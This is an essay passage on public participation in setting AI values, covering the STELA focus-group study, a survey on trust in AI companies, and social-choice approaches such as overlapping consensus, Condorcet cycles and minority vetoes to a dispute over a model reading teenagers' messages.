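Even a fair and careful consultation can leave every decision with the company. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. Participants may also get little in return for their time and knowledge. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) recommends paying them and working with them over a long period, which makes the exchange fairer but doesn't give them any control.

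In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for foundation models, large models that other organisations adapt to many purposes. They reason that the makers of such a model can't know all its uses, so the people they consult struggle to discuss anything specific. They propose an intermediate layer for each field, such as medicine or journalism, where people from that field would develop shared data, rules and oversight. Patients could then object to a hospital's specific plans. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on the ten projects in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, makes a related case for smaller exercises.

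Friedman and colleagues concede that value sensitive design has not directly addressed power, and that many of its projects assumed the organisation would do the right thing. The approach can still help people without power. Friedman, Kahn and Borning point out that a design which better protects people's values is a useful argument against anyone who says the original was the only reasonable choice. Citizens and employees can use this argument, but they need a regulator, a newspaper or a union to make the company listen.

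*STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, shows how much a well-run consultation can add and the limits of its influence. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech first suggested themes. The researchers then used one chatbot to provoke questionable replies from another on those themes, and picked exchanges that were neither harmless nor obviously offensive. Participants rated each exchange, discussed it with a moderator and rated it again. They received $150 each.

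In one exchange, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot says the user would probably be eligible. After learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years, it changes its answer because the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that this could discourage someone from studying. Another wanted the chatbot to say that it couldn't tell and to direct the user to someone who could.

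The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with published rules for three models. Some rules count in more than one category:

| Kind of rule | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Be humble, for example about what the user wants | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Do no harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
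| Be honest about being a chatbot | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respect human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The developers had concentrated on preventing harm, but the participants cared more about fairness between groups, useful context and a chatbot that doesn't sound overconfident. Their reasons also made familiar rules more specific. For example, a developer might ban bad advice in general, but participants explained that bad advice about financial aid could especially harm people from minorities.

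The absence of rules about human rights is weak evidence that participants didn't care about rights. The researchers had shown them exchanges about stereotypes and insults, and somebody discussing a scholarship is unlikely to bring up the right to vote. The study also had no focus group of people from outside the four groups. The difference between the participants' rules and the developers' rules could therefore come partly from the format, because anyone who spends 90 minutes discussing examples may ask for more context.

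Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully deliberative or participatory. Participants did not have to agree with each other, and they did not write the rules or choose the examples. The study didn't train a model on the rules. Consultations with experts showed that what the public wants can conflict with human rights or the law, and Bergman and colleagues suggest deferring to experts in such cases. That is a reasonable safeguard for minorities, but if the company chooses both the experts and the participants, it still has most of the control.

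Few Americans seem willing to leave decisions about AI to AI companies. In the Public Record survey, 15% trusted the companies to make these decisions, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. Seventy-one percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. People who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted the companies more, but about as many of them (74%) wanted government involvement.

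An AI company commissioned this survey, which makes the poor result for AI companies more believable. The results don't show whether people would trust a company more if it consulted the public. When respondents chose the three measures that would do most to make AI serve humanity, 47% included legal liability for harm and 29% included independent watchdogs with real power. Both measures would let outsiders hold a company to account, which interviews alone cannot do.

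### When people still disagree

Suppose a company has consulted widely on whether its model should read a teenager's messages for a parent, and parents disagree with teenagers and with each other. The company still has to decide whether the model will refuse, read the messages and tell the teenager, or read them in secret.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people can settle such questions without agreeing on the true morality, as long as they find principles for AI that they can all accept as fair despite their different beliefs. People can apparently accept a fair procedure even when they lose. Most participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues thought the moral graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest, although nothing in their lives depended on the outcome.

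Elicitation can contribute to several ways of reaching a decision, but each leaves something for politics:

| Way of deciding | What elicitation contributes | What it leaves to political decision |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | Each group's reasons, which show where the groups agree | What to do where they don't |
| Veil of ignorance | Accounts of what each outcome is like for the people in it | Whether the result binds people who now know their position |
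| Majority choice | A wider range of options and a count of support | Who may vote, and which rights no majority can remove |
| Minority veto | How strongly people object, and why | Who has a veto, and what happens after they use it |
| Separate settings | Which differences matter, and whom each setting affects | Who controls the settings, and within what limits |

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on a principle among people who accept it for different reasons. A religious parent and a civil liberties lawyer, for example, might both want a chatbot to alert a parent if a teenager's messages suggest suicide. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) looked for this kind of agreement about chatbots and mental health. It collected more than 1,000 statements from a representative sample of Americans and measured support for them across ages, religions, political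 parties and incomes.

Nobody can vote on 1,000 statements, so the researchers predicted the missing votes. If such predictions are wrong about a small group, they can show a consensus that doesn't exist. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models also systematically under-represent minority views. Even when people do agree, they may agree only about emergencies, which would leave the company without an answer for ordinary evenings.

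Gabriel also discusses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a rule without knowing who they will be. *CALMA* (2025) cites experiments by Laura Weidinger and colleagues in which the veil encouraged people to think about fairness when choosing principles for an AI. The researchers who studied parents and phones used a modest version of this idea by having participants switch roles. A fifty-year-old will still find it hard to imagine being fourteen, so he should probably read a few stories by teenagers before he chooses.

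Majority choice is simpler, but adults would outvote teenagers, and there may be no stable majority. Suppose people divide into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy matters most | Refuse | Tell the teenager | Read in secret |
| Safety matters most | Tell the teenager | Read in secret | Refuse |
| Avoiding a row matters most | Read in secret | Refuse | Tell the teenager |

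Two thirds of people would rather the model refuse than tell the teenager, two thirds would rather it tell the teenager than read in secret, and two thirds would rather it read in secret than refuse. Whichever option the company chooses, most people would have preferred another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the company puts the options to a vote two at a time, it can determine the winner by choosing the order of the votes. Interviews could help the company find a way out, because people who mainly fear an argument might accept a model that helps a parent raise the subject calmly.

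A minority veto, such as the threshold rule for strong objections, would protect teenagers from being outvoted. But the model has to do something even if people have vetoed all three options. Even refusing has consequences for a parent whose daughter is exchanging messages with an adult stranger. Whoever decides what happens after a veto may have more influence than the people who can veto.

The company could also avoid choosing a single answer. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) describes steerable pluralism, in which users or designers direct a model towards a particular set of values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to small models that each represent a community or outlook. Developers can add a small model for another community without retraining the general model.

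Separate settings work well when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it, such as whether a chatbot swears or gives religious advice. They work much less well for deciding whether a teenager's messages are read. If every parent could choose, Paul would decide for Ben, and also for Jon, whose messages are on Ben's phone. Settings for whole communities would have the same problem, because a teenager may not share the values of her parents' community. The company could learn from interviews with Ben and Jon how a secret reader would affect them, but legislators and courts should decide how much authority a father has over a fourteen-year-old's messages.
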